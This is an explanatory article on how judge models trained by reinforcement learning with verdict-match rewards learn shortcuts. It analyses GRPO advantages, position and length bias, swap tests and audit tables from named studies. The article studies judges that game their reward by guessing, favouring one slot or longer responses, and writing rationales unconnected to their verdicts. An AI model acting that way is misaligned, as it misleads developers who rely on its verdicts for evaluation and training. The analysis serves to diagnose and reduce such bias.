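# Shortcut learning in the reinforcement-learning training of judge models

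## How judge models are trained by rewarding correct verdicts

A judge model, or judge, is a language model that evaluates what other language models write. It reads a question and one or more responses, writes out its reasoning, called the rationale, and ends with a verdict such as "A is better". Papers also call the rationale a critique, thought or chain of thought.

In 2025 several research groups began to train judges by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each output and becomes more likely to produce the kind that earned more. A judge's reward usually depends only on whether its verdict matches a label the developers already hold, not on the content of its rationale. A judge trained this way could learn to assess responses carefully, but it could also learn to predict the label from something simpler, such as which response comes first or which is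 longer, and write a rationale that plays no part in the verdict.

### The judging task

A pairwise judge compares two responses that appear together in its input. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Think-J*, illustrate the task with a small sorting problem. With the responses relabelled A and B, it runs as follows:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Sort 9.01, 9.9 and 9.11 in descending order. |
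| Response A | 9.9, 9.11, 9.01 |
| Response B | The answer is 9.11, 9.9, 9.01. |
| Rationale | Response B has the better format, but its answer is wrong, because 9.9 is larger than 9.11. |
| Verdict | Response A is better. |

Their illustration also includes a weaker judge that picks Response B and praises its formatting and accuracy. Both rationales read like evaluations, but only one compares 9.9 with 9.11.

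Trained judges write longer rationales. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows its judge comparing two responses to a request for study notes on the history of the USA. The first response repeats itself ("tumultuous and tumultuous") and puts the founding in 1775. The second is a numbered list of fourteen dated events between 1776 and 1933. The rationale faults the first response for vagueness and repetition, corrects the founding date, credits the second with accurate specifics, and gives scores of 2 and 9 out of 10. Three human annotators had all chosen the second response, so the verdict is correct. A judge that habitually picked numbered lists, or whichever response came second, would have reached the same verdict.

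A pointwise judge scores one response at a time, so the order of the responses cannot affect its scores, but it may give two responses the same score and leave the comparison undecided. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained both pairwise and pointwise judges from the same pairs of responses. Their pointwise judge scores the two responses separately and is rewarded when the better one gets the higher score.

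Developers use judges to compare finished models on tasks that have no answer key, to pick the best of several candidate responses, and to supply the reward when they train another model. Papers call a judge in the last role a generative reward model. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) covers the second and third uses. To pick a response, the judge runs a knockout tournament among 32 candidates, which takes 31 comparisons. To train another model, the developers have that model write eight responses to each question. The judge compares each response with four others chosen at random. The developers convert its verdicts into Elo ratings, as in chess, and use those as the rewards. A judge biased towards long responses would therefore reward the other model for length.

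### Where the labels come from

Training a judge this way requires pairs of responses in which the better one is already known. The oldest source of these labels is people, who read two responses and mark the one they prefer. Huang and colleagues trained on two public collections of such choices, HelpSteer2 and HH-RLHF. Collecting human preferences is expensive, which is one reason Whitehouse and colleagues gave for not using them.

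When a question has a known answer, a program can label the responses. In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 outputs from Qwen and Llama models on competition problems from MATH and logical reading questions from ReClor. They paired correct outputs with incorrect ones and dropped every question on which all outputs were right or all were wrong, which left about 10,000 pairs. These labels depend only on the final answer, so a response that reaches the right answer through a faulty argument still counts as the better one.

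Developers can also deliberately generate the worse response. Whitehouse and colleagues took 17,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots. For each prompt, a language model wrote a distorted version of the instruction and answered it, and they used that answer as the worse response to the original prompt. They added 5,000 MATH prompts with wrong answers as the worse responses. The labels come from how the pairs were made, without anyone comparing the responses, so a WildChat label is correct as long as the distorted instruction produced a worse answer.

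In practice, many of the labels come from a fourth source, a stronger model. GPT-4 scored the 100,000 training examples for JudgeLRM, and *Reward Reasoning Model* uses 80,000 pairs that GPT-4o labelled. A judge trained on these labels learns the stronger model's preferences, including any about length or style.

### One training step

Earlier judges mostly learned by imitating sample rationales written by a stronger model. Reinforcement learning doesn't need these samples. Xu and colleagues point out that a judge's final outputs come from a small set, such as "A" or "B", so a program can check them against the label.

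The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical problems. For one pair of responses, a step goes like this:

1. The judge produces G different outputs for the same input. Each output, a rationale with its verdict, is a rollout. Xu and colleagues used G = 32.
2. A program extracts the verdict from each rollout and assigns a reward R, which is 1 if the verdict equals the label and 0 if it does not. This is the verdict-match reward.
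3. The program computes each rollout's advantage, A = (R − m) / s, where m is the mean reward of the group and s its standard deviation.
4. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one, in proportion to the size of A.

Suppose 24 of 32 rollouts reach the right verdict. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If only 8 are correct, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. If a share p of the group is correct, a correct rollout gets √((1−p)/p) and a wrong one −√(p/(1−p)), so rollouts with the rarer outcome get the advantage that is larger in absolute value. When all 32 agree, the standard deviation is zero. For JudgeLRM, Chen and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator, which makes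 every advantage zero in that case, so the judge learns nothing from that pair.

Some developers use +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. In principle this makes no difference, because normalising rewards by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any shift or rescaling. But Whitehouse and colleagues got somewhat different judges when they added a negative reward for wrong verdicts. Accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench was 85.4% with the negative reward and 85.7% without it, while on FollowBenchEval, which has only 205 pairs, it was 42.0% with it and 48.3% without. If they normalised rewards in this way, the two training setups were equivalent, and the gaps between their scores roughly show how much chance alone can change a result.

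The fourth step matters most for shortcut learning. For each token, the update takes the ratio of its probability under the new parameters to its probability under the old ones, multiplies that ratio by the advantage A, and removes any incentive to push the ratio beyond a set limit (20% either way in J4R). A is the same for every token in the rollout, from the first word of the rationale to the last letter of the verdict. Xu and colleagues measured the output of several reinforcement-trained judges on one benchmark and found average lengths from about 270 to about 1,800 tokens, of which the verdict takes up only a handful.

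In the earlier sorting problem, 24 of 32 rollouts were correct. If a rollout's rationale includes the false claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 but the rollout reaches the correct verdict, Response A, every token gets +0.58, including those in the false claim. If a rollout compares the numbers correctly but names the wrong response, every token gets −1.73, including those in the correct comparison.

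If sound rationales lead to the right verdict more often than unsound ones, they receive a higher advantage on average over many thousands of pairs, and training makes them more likely. This works only if the verdict depends on what the rationale contains. If the judge would give the same verdict whatever it had written first, sound and unsound rationales receive the same reward on average, and the updates to the rationale amount to noise.

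### The systems that established the approach

Five systems from 2025 recur in the literature. They differ in starting model, data and reward.

JudgeLRM, from the National University of Singapore, trains Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3 or 7 billion parameters on the 100,000 examples with GPT-4 scores. The judge receives a reward of 2.0 if its scores pick the same winner as GPT-4's and −1.5 if they do not. It can receive up to 1.2 more for scoring close to GPT-4 and for separating the two answers by at least as many points as GPT-4 did, and up to 1.0 for correct format.

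In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) first train Qwen2.5-Instruct models to imitate about 8,700 rationales from stronger models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They then apply reinforcement learning on public preference pairs and on pairs for code and mathematics. The reward depends only on the verdict, +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is not. A second version skips the imitation stage and starts from Qwen models already trained on long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1.

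The judge in *Reward Reasoning Model* also starts from Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It trains on a much larger mixture of about 420,000 pairs, with labels from public preference collections, GPT-4o and rule-based answer checks. Its reward is again +1 or −1.

J1, from Meta, starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and trains only on the 22,000 constructed pairs. The reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. One variant gives the 1 only when the judge is right with the pair shown in both orders.

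J4R, from Salesforce, starts from either Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or CompassJudger-7B, which had already been trained as a judge. It trains on the 10,000 answer-checked pairs, and it adds 0.5 to the verdict reward of 1 or 0 if the format is correct and subtracts 0.5 if it is not. Xu and colleagues also changed GRPO so that each group contains rollouts for both orders of the responses.

None of the five rewards includes a term for the claims in the rationale. J1 and J4R account for response order in training, whereas JudgeLRM and Reward Reasoning Model use a prompt instruction as their stated safeguard against order and length effects. JudgeLRM's prompt includes the instruction "Avoid order, length, style or other bias." Reward Reasoning Model's prompt states that order should not affect the judgment, since either response is equally likely to be the better one, and that a longer response is not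 necessarily better. Neither reward depends on whether the judge complied, so a rollout that reaches the right verdict receives the same reward whether or not it follows the instruction.

### Shortcuts, and where they come from

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on which response is better. Position is the clearest example. If the better response comes first in 60 of every 100 training pairs, a judge that always answers "A" matches the label 60% of the time, whatever the responses contain. Length is less clear-cut, because a longer response is sometimes better when it covers more of the question. The prompt in *Reward Reasoning Model* therefore asks whether the length suits the instruction. Length becomes a shortcut when the judge relies on it even though the extra text adds nothing.

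Chen and colleagues describe a likely case of shortcut learning in the RM-R1 paper. A user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. One chatbot lists eleven without explanation, and the other lists seven and explains them. A judge trained with reinforcement learning but no imitation stage favoured the longer list, calling it comprehensive and well organised. RM-R1 chose the shorter one, and its stated reason was that the longer list includes symptoms untypical of the disease. The researchers conclude that the judge without the imitation stage relies on superficial features such as the number of suggestions. RM-R1's reasoning is also open to question, because it counts vision loss as untypical, although damage to the retina is a known complication of the disease.

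The example sets one trained judge beside another, so it cannot reveal where the attraction to long lists came from. Reinforcement learning may have created it. The starting model may have had it already, and training may have made it stronger. Or training may simply have left it in place, perhaps somewhat weaker than before. These are three separate questions about any shortcut:

- Does reinforcement learning create it? In that case the starting model's verdicts do not depend on the feature and the trained judge's verdicts do.
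- Does reinforcement learning strengthen it? In that case both depend on the feature, the trained judge more so.
- Does reinforcement learning fail to remove it? In that case the dependence stays level, or shrinks without disappearing.

Telling these apart requires taking the same measurement on the model before and after training, because testing only the finished judge is not enough. It is preferable to also compare a second training run that differs in only one respect, such as the balance of labels or the reward.

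Creation from nothing is plausibly the rarest of the three, because GRPO can't reinforce a habit that never appears in the sampled rollouts. Xu and colleagues cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards mainly makes a model favour correct reasoning it could already produce, and they use it to explain why J4R did better when it started from an existing judge. The same would apply to bad habits. If some rollouts lean slightly towards the first response from the outset, training could amplify that lean whenever it happens to match the label. This is an inference from the mechanism, though, and a model's habits can drift a long way over thousands of small updates.

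The remedy also depends on where the shortcut came from. If training creates or strengthens a shortcut, the fault lies in the data or the reward, and a developer can look for the regularity that the judge picked up. If training only fails to remove a shortcut, clean data may not be enough, and the developer has to add something that penalizes its use.

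## What a verdict reward pays a judge that guesses

Under the verdict-match reward, a shortcut's average reward depends only on how often its verdict matches the label, so it can be calculated before training a judge. The GRPO formulas then give the size and direction of the resulting update. Experiments are needed to find out whether real judges learn the shortcut.

### Two verdicts against many answers

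Developers took the verdict-match reward from mathematics training, where a model earns 1 if its final answer equals the known one. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) that the same reward reveals much less about a judge. An open mathematics problem has a huge number of possible answers, so a model that reaches the correct one has very probably reasoned its way there. A pairwise judge, however, has only two possible verdicts, so it is right half the time even if it ignores both responses. Li, Wang and colleagues make the same argument in *EnGRICH* (2026).

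Wang and colleagues give the example of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge correctly prefers the first, but it says that both are factually correct and that the first is better structured. The human annotator preferred the first because the second contains historical errors. The judge would still receive the full reward even though it missed those errors.

Mathematics training has the same problem with multiple-choice and true/false questions, which developers drop or rewrite so that the model has to supply the answer itself. Wang and colleagues point out that pairwise comparisons can't be handled this way, because choosing between two responses is the task. Scoring responses one at a time barely helps. If a pointwise judge gave every response a random whole score from 1 to 10, the better response would score higher 45% of the time and tie 10% of the time.

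Some mathematics answers can be guessed too, so the contrast is one of degree. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, sorted the answers in the MATH training set by form. About a quarter are whole numbers between −10 and 10. A random pick from that range would match such an answer one time in 21, and a model that always answered "2" would be right on 2.7% of all problems. Both odds are far below the one-in-two chance of guessing a two-way verdict. When Wang, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro check the reasoning behind correct outputs, it almost never found invalid reasoning behind correct mathematics answers, but it often found flawed rationales behind correct verdicts.

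### What three guessing rules earn

The table covers three rules that involve no evaluation: always answer A, flip a coin, and pick the longer response. Its figures are calculated, not measured, and assume that the longer response is better in 60% of pairs, wherever it appears. The table also gives two measures that require showing the judge each pair twice, with the responses swapped the second time. Consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same response both times, and consistent accuracy is the share on which it picks the right response both times.

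| Rule | Mean reward, labels balanced | Mean reward, A correct in 70% of pairs | Consistency | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Flip a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| Pick the longer response | 0.6 | 0.6 | 100% | 60% |

A judge that always answers A picks a different response when the order is swapped, so its consistency is zero. A judge that flips a coin picks the same response in both orders for half of all pairs, and the correct response in both orders for a quarter. A judge that follows the length rule ignores position, so its choice stays the same.

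These rewards can match or exceed what a starting model earns by reading the responses. One model that Wang, Wang and colleagues train, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, starts out correct on 60.0% of pairs in HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences. A length rule that worked on 60% of pairs would do just as well, and if 70% of the labels were A, always answering A would do better.

A real judge is more likely to mix evaluation with a fallback rule. Suppose it can soundly evaluate 40% of pairs and flips a coin on the rest. Its average reward is then 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.70. If it picks the longer response on the rest instead, its average reward is 0.76. To gain the same 0.06 while still flipping coins, it would have to learn to evaluate another 12% of all pairs. The length rule is presumably easier to learn.

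The standard defence is to swap the order of each pair, which works against the two rules that depend on position or chance. When judges are tested on both orders, always answering A has a consistent accuracy of 0% and flipping a coin has 25%. Training on every pair in both orders puts exactly half the labels on A, which cuts the reward for always answering A from 0.7 to 0.5. The length rule still scores 0.6 in both cases.

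Developers can also build the swap into the reward. In one variant of J1, the judge earns 1 only when it is right in both orders, so always-A averages 0, the coin 0.25 and the length rule 0.6. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026), which trains a judge alongside a model that writes responses, uses a base reward of +1 or −1 and adds 1 when the judge is right in both orders. The same three strategies then average 0, 0.25 and 0.8. Under either scheme, the length rule's lead over the coin grows, from 0.1 with the plain reward to 0.35 with J1's variant. Adding the swap removes the reward for relying on position, but the judge can still earn reward from any shortcut that doesn't depend on order. The length rule is 100% consistent, so a developer who tracked only consistency would miss that it fails on every pair in which the shorter response is better.

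### What GRPO does with a lucky verdict

Wang, Wang and colleagues sample 8 rollouts for each pair. A judge that guesses at random gets 4 of them right on average, and the formula √((1−p)/p) then gives each correct rollout an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The four rollouts with correct verdicts may still contain false claims about the responses, and the update reinforces those claims along with the verdict.

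Much of this cancels over many pairs, because a false claim that turns up equally often in lucky and unlucky rollouts is pushed up as much as down. Training does favour a tendency that matches the label more often than chance, and the formula shows how strongly. Let s be the share of rollouts that pick the longer response, and assume the judge has no other information about which response is better.

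1. When the longer response is the better one, a rollout that picked it gets +√((1−s)/s).
2. When the shorter response is the better one, the same rollout gets −√((1−s)/s).
3. The first case covers 60% of pairs and the second 40%, so the average is 0.2 × √((1−s)/s).

The average is +0.2 when half the rollouts pick the longer response and +0.1 when 80% do. It stays positive until every rollout does, so training keeps pushing the judge towards the length rule. If A is correct in 70% of pairs, the same calculation gives rollouts that answer A an average of 0.4 × √((1−s)/s), where s is now the share answering A. This is twice the average for the length rule at the same share. With balanced labels the average is zero, so training doesn't steadily push the judge towards A, but it also doesn't push the judge back if it has drifted towards A by chance.

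This derivation leaves out sound evaluation, which would get a higher reward than the length rule because it is also right on the 40% of pairs where the length rule is wrong. Training favors the length rule only if sound evaluations are rare among the sampled rollouts.

A judge that guesses also receives unusually large updates. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows that, in a version of GRPO without the limit on the probability ratio, the update is largest when half the responses in a group are correct. A half-correct group plausibly means that a problem is at the edge of a mathematics model's ability, but it may mean that a judge is guessing on a pair. The judge's largest updates would then carry the least information about its rationales.

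### Rare successes and the spurious advantage

A single rollout gets its largest advantage when it is the only correct one. With 1 correct rollout in 16, the advantage is √15 ≈ 3.87, almost four times what it would be in a group with 8 correct. Wang, Basu and colleagues regard this as a flaw in GRPO whenever guessing can succeed. They split the probability of a correct answer into two parts:

p = p_r + (1 − p_r) × p_g

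Here p_r is the probability of reaching the answer by reasoning, and p_g is the probability of hitting it some other way. On a question with k options, a random guess gives p_g = 1/k. The spurious advantage is the part of the advantage that comes from the second term. On open mathematics problems p_g is close to zero, so a large advantage for a rare success makes sense, because the success probably came from good reasoning. On a four-option question, 16 random guesses produce 4 correct rollouts on average. A group of 16 with only one correct rollout has done worse than that, yet the correct rollout gets an advantage of 3.87.

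The split gives a simple result for judges. With two verdicts, k is 2, and a judge that guesses whenever its reasoning fails is wrong on half of its guesses. Lucky verdicts are then exactly as common as wrong ones, so a judge with accuracy a owes a share (1 − a)/a of its correct verdicts to luck:

| Accuracy | Share of correct verdicts that are lucky |
|---|---|
| 60% | 67% |
| 70% | 43% |
| 80% | 25% |
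| 90% | 11% |

These shares assume that a judge whose reasoning fails picks its verdict by a fair coin flip, which may not be true of real judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro is right on 82% of HelpSteer3 pairs, so the formula predicts that 22% of its correct verdicts follow failed reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues found flawed rationales behind 26%. For a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge with 65% accuracy, the formula predicts 54%, and they measured 44%. The formula is roughly right, but its estimate is too low for Gemini and too high for the RM-R1 judge.

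A coin-flipping judge has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of producing a group with exactly 1 correct rollout in 16. Such groups come from judges that heavily favor one answer. If a judge answers A in 95% of rollouts, then on pairs where B is better it has a 37% chance of producing exactly one correct rollout in 16. That rollout gets 3.87 whether it contains a sound evaluation that the others missed or is just a stray B.

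To test their account, Wang, Basu and colleagues replaced GRPO's advantage with SignBalance. Every correct rollout gets +1, however rare it is. Each wrong one gets minus the number of correct rollouts divided by the number of wrong ones, so the group's advantages still sum to zero. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on the 7,500 MATH problems with 16 rollouts per problem and tested it on eight benchmarks, four with open answers and four with answers from a small set. The table gives accuracy in per cent on five of them and the mean of all eight.

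| Benchmark | Answers | Untrained | GRPO | SignBalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT-Math | 4 options | 59.4 | 65.6 | 71.9 |
| AQuA | 5 options | 31.9 | 29.5 | 35.4 |
| MMLU-math | 4 options | 52.5 | 52.9 | 54.1 |
| GSM8K | open | 47.2 | 49.9 | 49.7 |
| MATH-500 | open | 48.4 | 56.6 | 53.6 |
| Mean of all eight | | 33.0 | 34.2 | 36.6 |

The pattern fits their account, with the clearest gains where guessing is possible and a loss on MATH-500, but the evidence is weaker than the size of the gaps suggests. Every SAT-Math score is a multiple of 1/64, which implies a test of 64 questions and a lead of only four questions. Wang, Basu and colleagues also chose each run's best checkpoint by its mean on these same benchmarks. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that changes clipping and sampling, reached a mean of 36.3, almost as high as SignBalance. SignBalance did stay ahead of GRPO on three of the multiple-choice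 tests for most of training, so its lead over GRPO does not depend on one lucky checkpoint. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the lead in the mean shrank to 1.0 point. On question answering with a search tool, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 37.8%, compared with 36.0% for the established method Search-R1.

They also print a GRPO-trained model's answer to a question about the largest factor of 54,321 other than 54,321 itself. The model correctly derives 18,107, which is option C, but then answers B. Wang, Basu and colleagues read this as a learned habit of choosing letters independently of the derivation, though two printed examples are too few to show how common the habit is. A judge with the same habit would write a sound rationale and then name the wrong response.

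None of these experiments trained a judge. The formulas apply to any reward with two values, but judges may not see the same gains. When half of a group is correct, SignBalance gives the same +1 and −1 as GRPO, so it would change nothing for a coin-flipping judge.

### When every rollout gives the same verdict

Once a judge has settled on always answering A, all its rollouts on a pair get the same reward, which is 1 if A is better and 0 if B is better. Because the rewards in the group are identical, the pair produces no update. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives this for groups that are all correct and groups that are all wrong, and warns that loss and accuracy curves can look stable while it happens. The reward therefore cannot correct the judge, which remains wrong on half of a balanced dataset.

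*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) presents the same property as a strength, because GRPO skips problems that are too easy or too hard and concentrates on those at the limit of the model's ability. That interpretation fails for a judge that always picks A. Half the pairs in its balanced training set would look very easy and half very hard, when the two halves differ only in the position of the better response.

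The updates weaken well before the judge's verdicts stop varying. The next table gives the calculated share of groups in which every rollout has the same verdict, assuming the judge leans towards A by the same amount on every pair.

| Share of rollouts answering A | Groups of 8 | Groups of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 43% | 3% |
| 95% | 66% | 19% |
| 99% | 92% | 72% |

Larger groups, such as the 32 rollouts used for J4R, therefore preserve the signal for longer. Sampling temperature also matters. Wang, Wang and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely outputs likelier. If the preference for A arises entirely at the verdict token, this raises the probability of A from 90% to about 96%, and the share of uniform groups of 8 from 43% to about 71%.

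The remaining mixed groups help only if the judge gives its rare B verdicts more often when B is better. In a group of 8, a lone B verdict gets +2.65 when B is better and −2.65 when A is. These values cancel if the judge answers B equally often in both cases, but if it favors the correct case, the balance is positive and training can strengthen its ability to tell when B is better.

Training can still change the judge when a group is completely uniform. As a lemma in *ExTra* (2026) states, the reward contributes nothing in that case, but a KL penalty still acts if the developers use one. This penalty pulls a model back towards a reference model, usually the one training started from, so it can undo a lean that training created but not one the model started with. Two rollouts with the same verdict may also earn different amounts if the reward covers more than the verdict. J4R's reward also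 depends on the format of the output, and JudgeLRM's on how close the scores are to GPT-4's. Only JudgeLRM's extra terms concern the responses being judged. Updates from other pairs can also shift the judge, since all pairs train the same parameters.

How often uniform groups occur depends on the task. *TSPO* (2026) reports that, throughout the training of search agents, all five rollouts were wrong in at least 40% of groups. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), Ye, Zhang and colleagues trained models on mathematics and rewarded each answer for agreeing with the rest of its group. Unlike the verdict-match reward, this directly rewards uniformity. Accuracy fell sharply while the answers rapidly became less varied, until the models gave the same answer across whole batches of problems.

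The most direct measurement for judges comes from Li and colleagues, who built a repair for groups in which every verdict is wrong. A second model lists the points a good rationale should cover, then takes one of the failed rollouts and marks the points it missed or got wrong. The judge tries again with that list, without seeing the label. If the new verdict is correct, the new rollout replaces the failed one, so the group has mixed rewards again. Li and colleagues trained Gemma3-12B with and without the repair, keeping the rest of their method the same, including a reward for the quality of the rationale. Mean accuracy over seven benchmarks was 70.3% with the repair and 69.3% without it. Most of the difference came from RewardBench 2, where accuracy was 59.9% with the repair and 55.7% without it. The repair made no difference on HREF, a benchmark for following instructions.

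## Order dependence in finished judges

Balanced training labels do not correct a judge that already favors responses in one position. Researchers check a finished judge for this bias with the swap test, in which they show it every pair of responses twice, reversing the order the second time.

### What a flip can mean

Each pair has four possible outcomes:

| Verdict when the better response is first | Verdict when it is second | Outcome |
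|---|---|---|
| A | B | Right twice |
| B | A | Wrong twice |
| A | A | Always first |
| B | B | Always second |

Consistency counts the pairs that a judge gets right in both orders or wrong in both orders. On every other pair, whatever the cause, the judge picked the same slot both times even though the responses had been swapped. On those pairs, a judge that guesses at random picks the first slot both times about as often as it picks the second slot both times, while a judge that prefers the first slot mostly picks the first.

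### J4R's audit

Xu, Zhou and colleagues ran the swap test on 11 judges before they designed the training method for J4R. Three of their four benchmarks need little reasoning: HHH (helpfulness and safety), LFQA (long answers to open questions) and InstruSum (summaries). The fourth, JudgeBench, has 350 pairs on difficult questions in mathematics, coding, logic and specialist knowledge. Consistency fell as the task got harder and was lowest on JudgeBench. They concluded that judges guess at random on such pairs.

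They also built a larger test, ReasoningJudgeBench, with 1,483 pairs. Most pairs contain a correct and an incorrect GPT-4o answer to the same question, matched as closely as possible in length. The table gives percentages of pairs. "Right twice" is consistent accuracy. The last two columns are calculated from the published consistency by subtraction.

| Judge | JudgeBench: right twice | ReasoningJudgeBench: right twice | Wrong twice | Flipped |
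|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained by reinforcement learning* | | | | |
| JudgeLRM-7B* | 33.7 | 11.9 | 42.4 | 45.7 |
| RM-R1-7B* | 16.3 | 15.1 | 33.0 | 51.9 |
| RM-R1-14B | 46.9 | 43.7 | 21.8 | 34.5 |
| RM-R1-32B | 54.3 | 46.4 | 20.0 | 33.7 |
| *Trained as judges in other ways* | | | | |
| CompassJudger-7B | 49.1 | 37.8 | 29.4 | 32.8 |
| CompassJudger-14B | 50.3 | 37.7 | 26.1 | 36.2 |
| CompassJudger-32B | 54.6 | 46.5 | 27.5 | 26.0 |
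| *General models* | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.9 | 30.2 | 27.6 | 42.2 |
| GPT-4o | 50.3 | 45.3 | 28.3 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.9 | 58.5 | 14.4 | 27.1 |
| o1 | 83.7 | 73.1 | 14.4 | 12.5 |

The asterisks mark two judges, JudgeLRM-7B and RM-R1-7B, with systematic output-format problems that lower their scores for a reason unrelated to position. A judge that guessed would be right twice on 25% of pairs and wrong twice on another 25%, but JudgeLRM-7B is right twice on 12% and wrong twice on 42%. The rows for these two judges are therefore little evidence of how well they evaluate.

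RM-R1-32B and CompassJudger-32B pick the right response in both orders almost equally often. RM-R1-32B changes its verdict on a third of pairs when the order is swapped, compared with a quarter for CompassJudger-32B, but CompassJudger-32B more often picks the wrong response in both orders. Ranking the judges by consistency alone would put CompassJudger-32B well ahead, although RM-R1-32B is right slightly more often in a single order (63% against 60%).

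### Guessing or a preferred slot

Two different kinds of judge could produce RM-R1-14B's flips. The first guesses at random on 69% of pairs, which accounts for all the flips and, by luck, makes it right in both orders on 17% of pairs and wrong in both on another 17%. It evaluates the remaining 31%, mostly correctly. The second always answers A on 34.5% of pairs and evaluates the rest, getting two in three right. Both reproduce the table row exactly, so consistency and consistent accuracy are not enough to distinguish them.

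A fall in consistency on harder tasks doesn't show whether a judge has a position bias. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when the two responses are close in quality. A judge with a mild preference for one slot would follow it mainly on close calls, so it would also change its verdict more often when the order was swapped as pairs got harder. *ConsistRM* (2026) offers a related hypothesis, that on challenging samples a model learns shallow links between prompt and answer instead of robust reasoning.

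Comparing a judge's accuracy before and after swapping the order of every pair can miss order dependence. If the better response comes first in half the pairs, a judge that always answers A scores 50% both times.

Two other measurements distinguish a judge that always answers A from one that flips a coin. The first is the share of A verdicts. Over both passes together, the correct verdict is A exactly half the time, so any other share indicates a lean toward one slot. The second is accuracy split by the slot of the better response. Always answering A gives 100% when that response is first and 0% when it is second, while flipping a coin gives 50% in both cases. If F and S are these two accuracies and every output contains a readable verdict, the share of A verdicts is ½ + (F − S)/2, so the share and the gap between the accuracies can each be calculated from the other.

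*FormalRewardBench* (2026) reports the split for 250 pairs of proofs. In most pairs, both proofs are in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and one of them fails the check. The benchmark also gives the share of pairs on which a judge picks the same proof in both orders, which is enough to work out how many flips go each way:

| Judge | Accuracy, correct proof first | Accuracy, correct proof second | Always first | Always second |
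|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 94.9 | 9.8 | 85.5 | 0.4 |
| LMUnit-72B | 66.4 | 40.8 | 29.6 | 4.0 |
| CompassJudger-14B | 55.6 | 38.8 | 20.4 | 3.6 |
| RISE-Judge-7B | 33.2 | 58.4 | 1.2 | 26.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0 | 69.7 | 25.2 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.7 | 58.6 | 29.9 | 18.8 |
| GPT-4o | 45.7 | 53.4 | 22.7 | 30.4 |

Random guessing would make the last two columns equal. GPT-4o comes fairly close, and part of its flipping is probably sampling noise, because the test ran at a temperature of 1.0. The trained judges LMUnit-72B, CompassJudger-14B and RISE-Judge-7B each flip mostly in one direction, though not all in the same direction. For RISE-Judge-7B, flips towards the second slot outnumber the others by 22 to 1. On these proofs, J4R's explanation fits GPT-4o much better than it fits the three trained judges.

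### Judges trained with a verdict reward

None of those judges was trained with a verdict-match reward. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested judges that were trained this way, including the 7-billion-parameter judge from *Reward Reasoning Model* and both versions of RM-R1-7B. They measured accuracy with each dataset's original response order and again with every pair swapped. The table gives both accuracies on three instruction-following benchmarks.

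| Judge | PPE-IFEval | IFBench | InfoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Reasoning Model, 7B | 29.6 / 75.8 | 30.2 / 74.2 | 62.3 / 74.2 |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen2.5-Instruct) | 54.8 / 50.4 | 53.8 / 54.1 | 81.8 / 69.9 |
| RM-R1-7B (DeepSeek-R1 distilled) | 52.8 / 54.7 | 53.2 / 60.6 | 78.3 / 68.4 |

These accuracies are per order, so if the better response came first in exactly half the pairs, they would be equal even for a judge that prefers one slot. If the better response comes first in a share q of pairs in the dataset's own order, the gap between the two orders is (2q − 1) × (F − S), where F and S are the judge's accuracies when the better response is first and second. Since 2q − 1 lies between −1 and 1, the gap is never larger in size than the difference between F and S. On PPE-IFEval, the Reward Reasoning Model judge's accuracies for the two slots therefore differ by at least 46 points, and it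 picks the same slot in both orders on at least 46% of pairs. Xu, Liu and colleagues ran each earlier judge with its official prompt, which for this judge includes an instruction to disregard order, so the instruction did not prevent the preference.

The same formula limits how strongly RM-R1 can prefer a slot. A gap of 46 points requires the dataset's own order to put the better response in one slot in at least 73% of pairs. With labels that uneven, a strong slot preference in RM-R1 would also produce a large gap. The gaps for its two versions are 4.4 and 1.9 points, so their accuracy can differ by about 10 points at most depending on which slot holds the better response. Both versions are right on little more than half of these pairs. That fits J4R's idea of guessing, although a judge that followed an uninformative feature of the text, such as length, would also score about 50% and would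 never change its choice when the responses were swapped. On InfoBench, however, both versions have gaps of 10 to 12 points, so they do lean towards a slot there.

### Audits of bias across many judges

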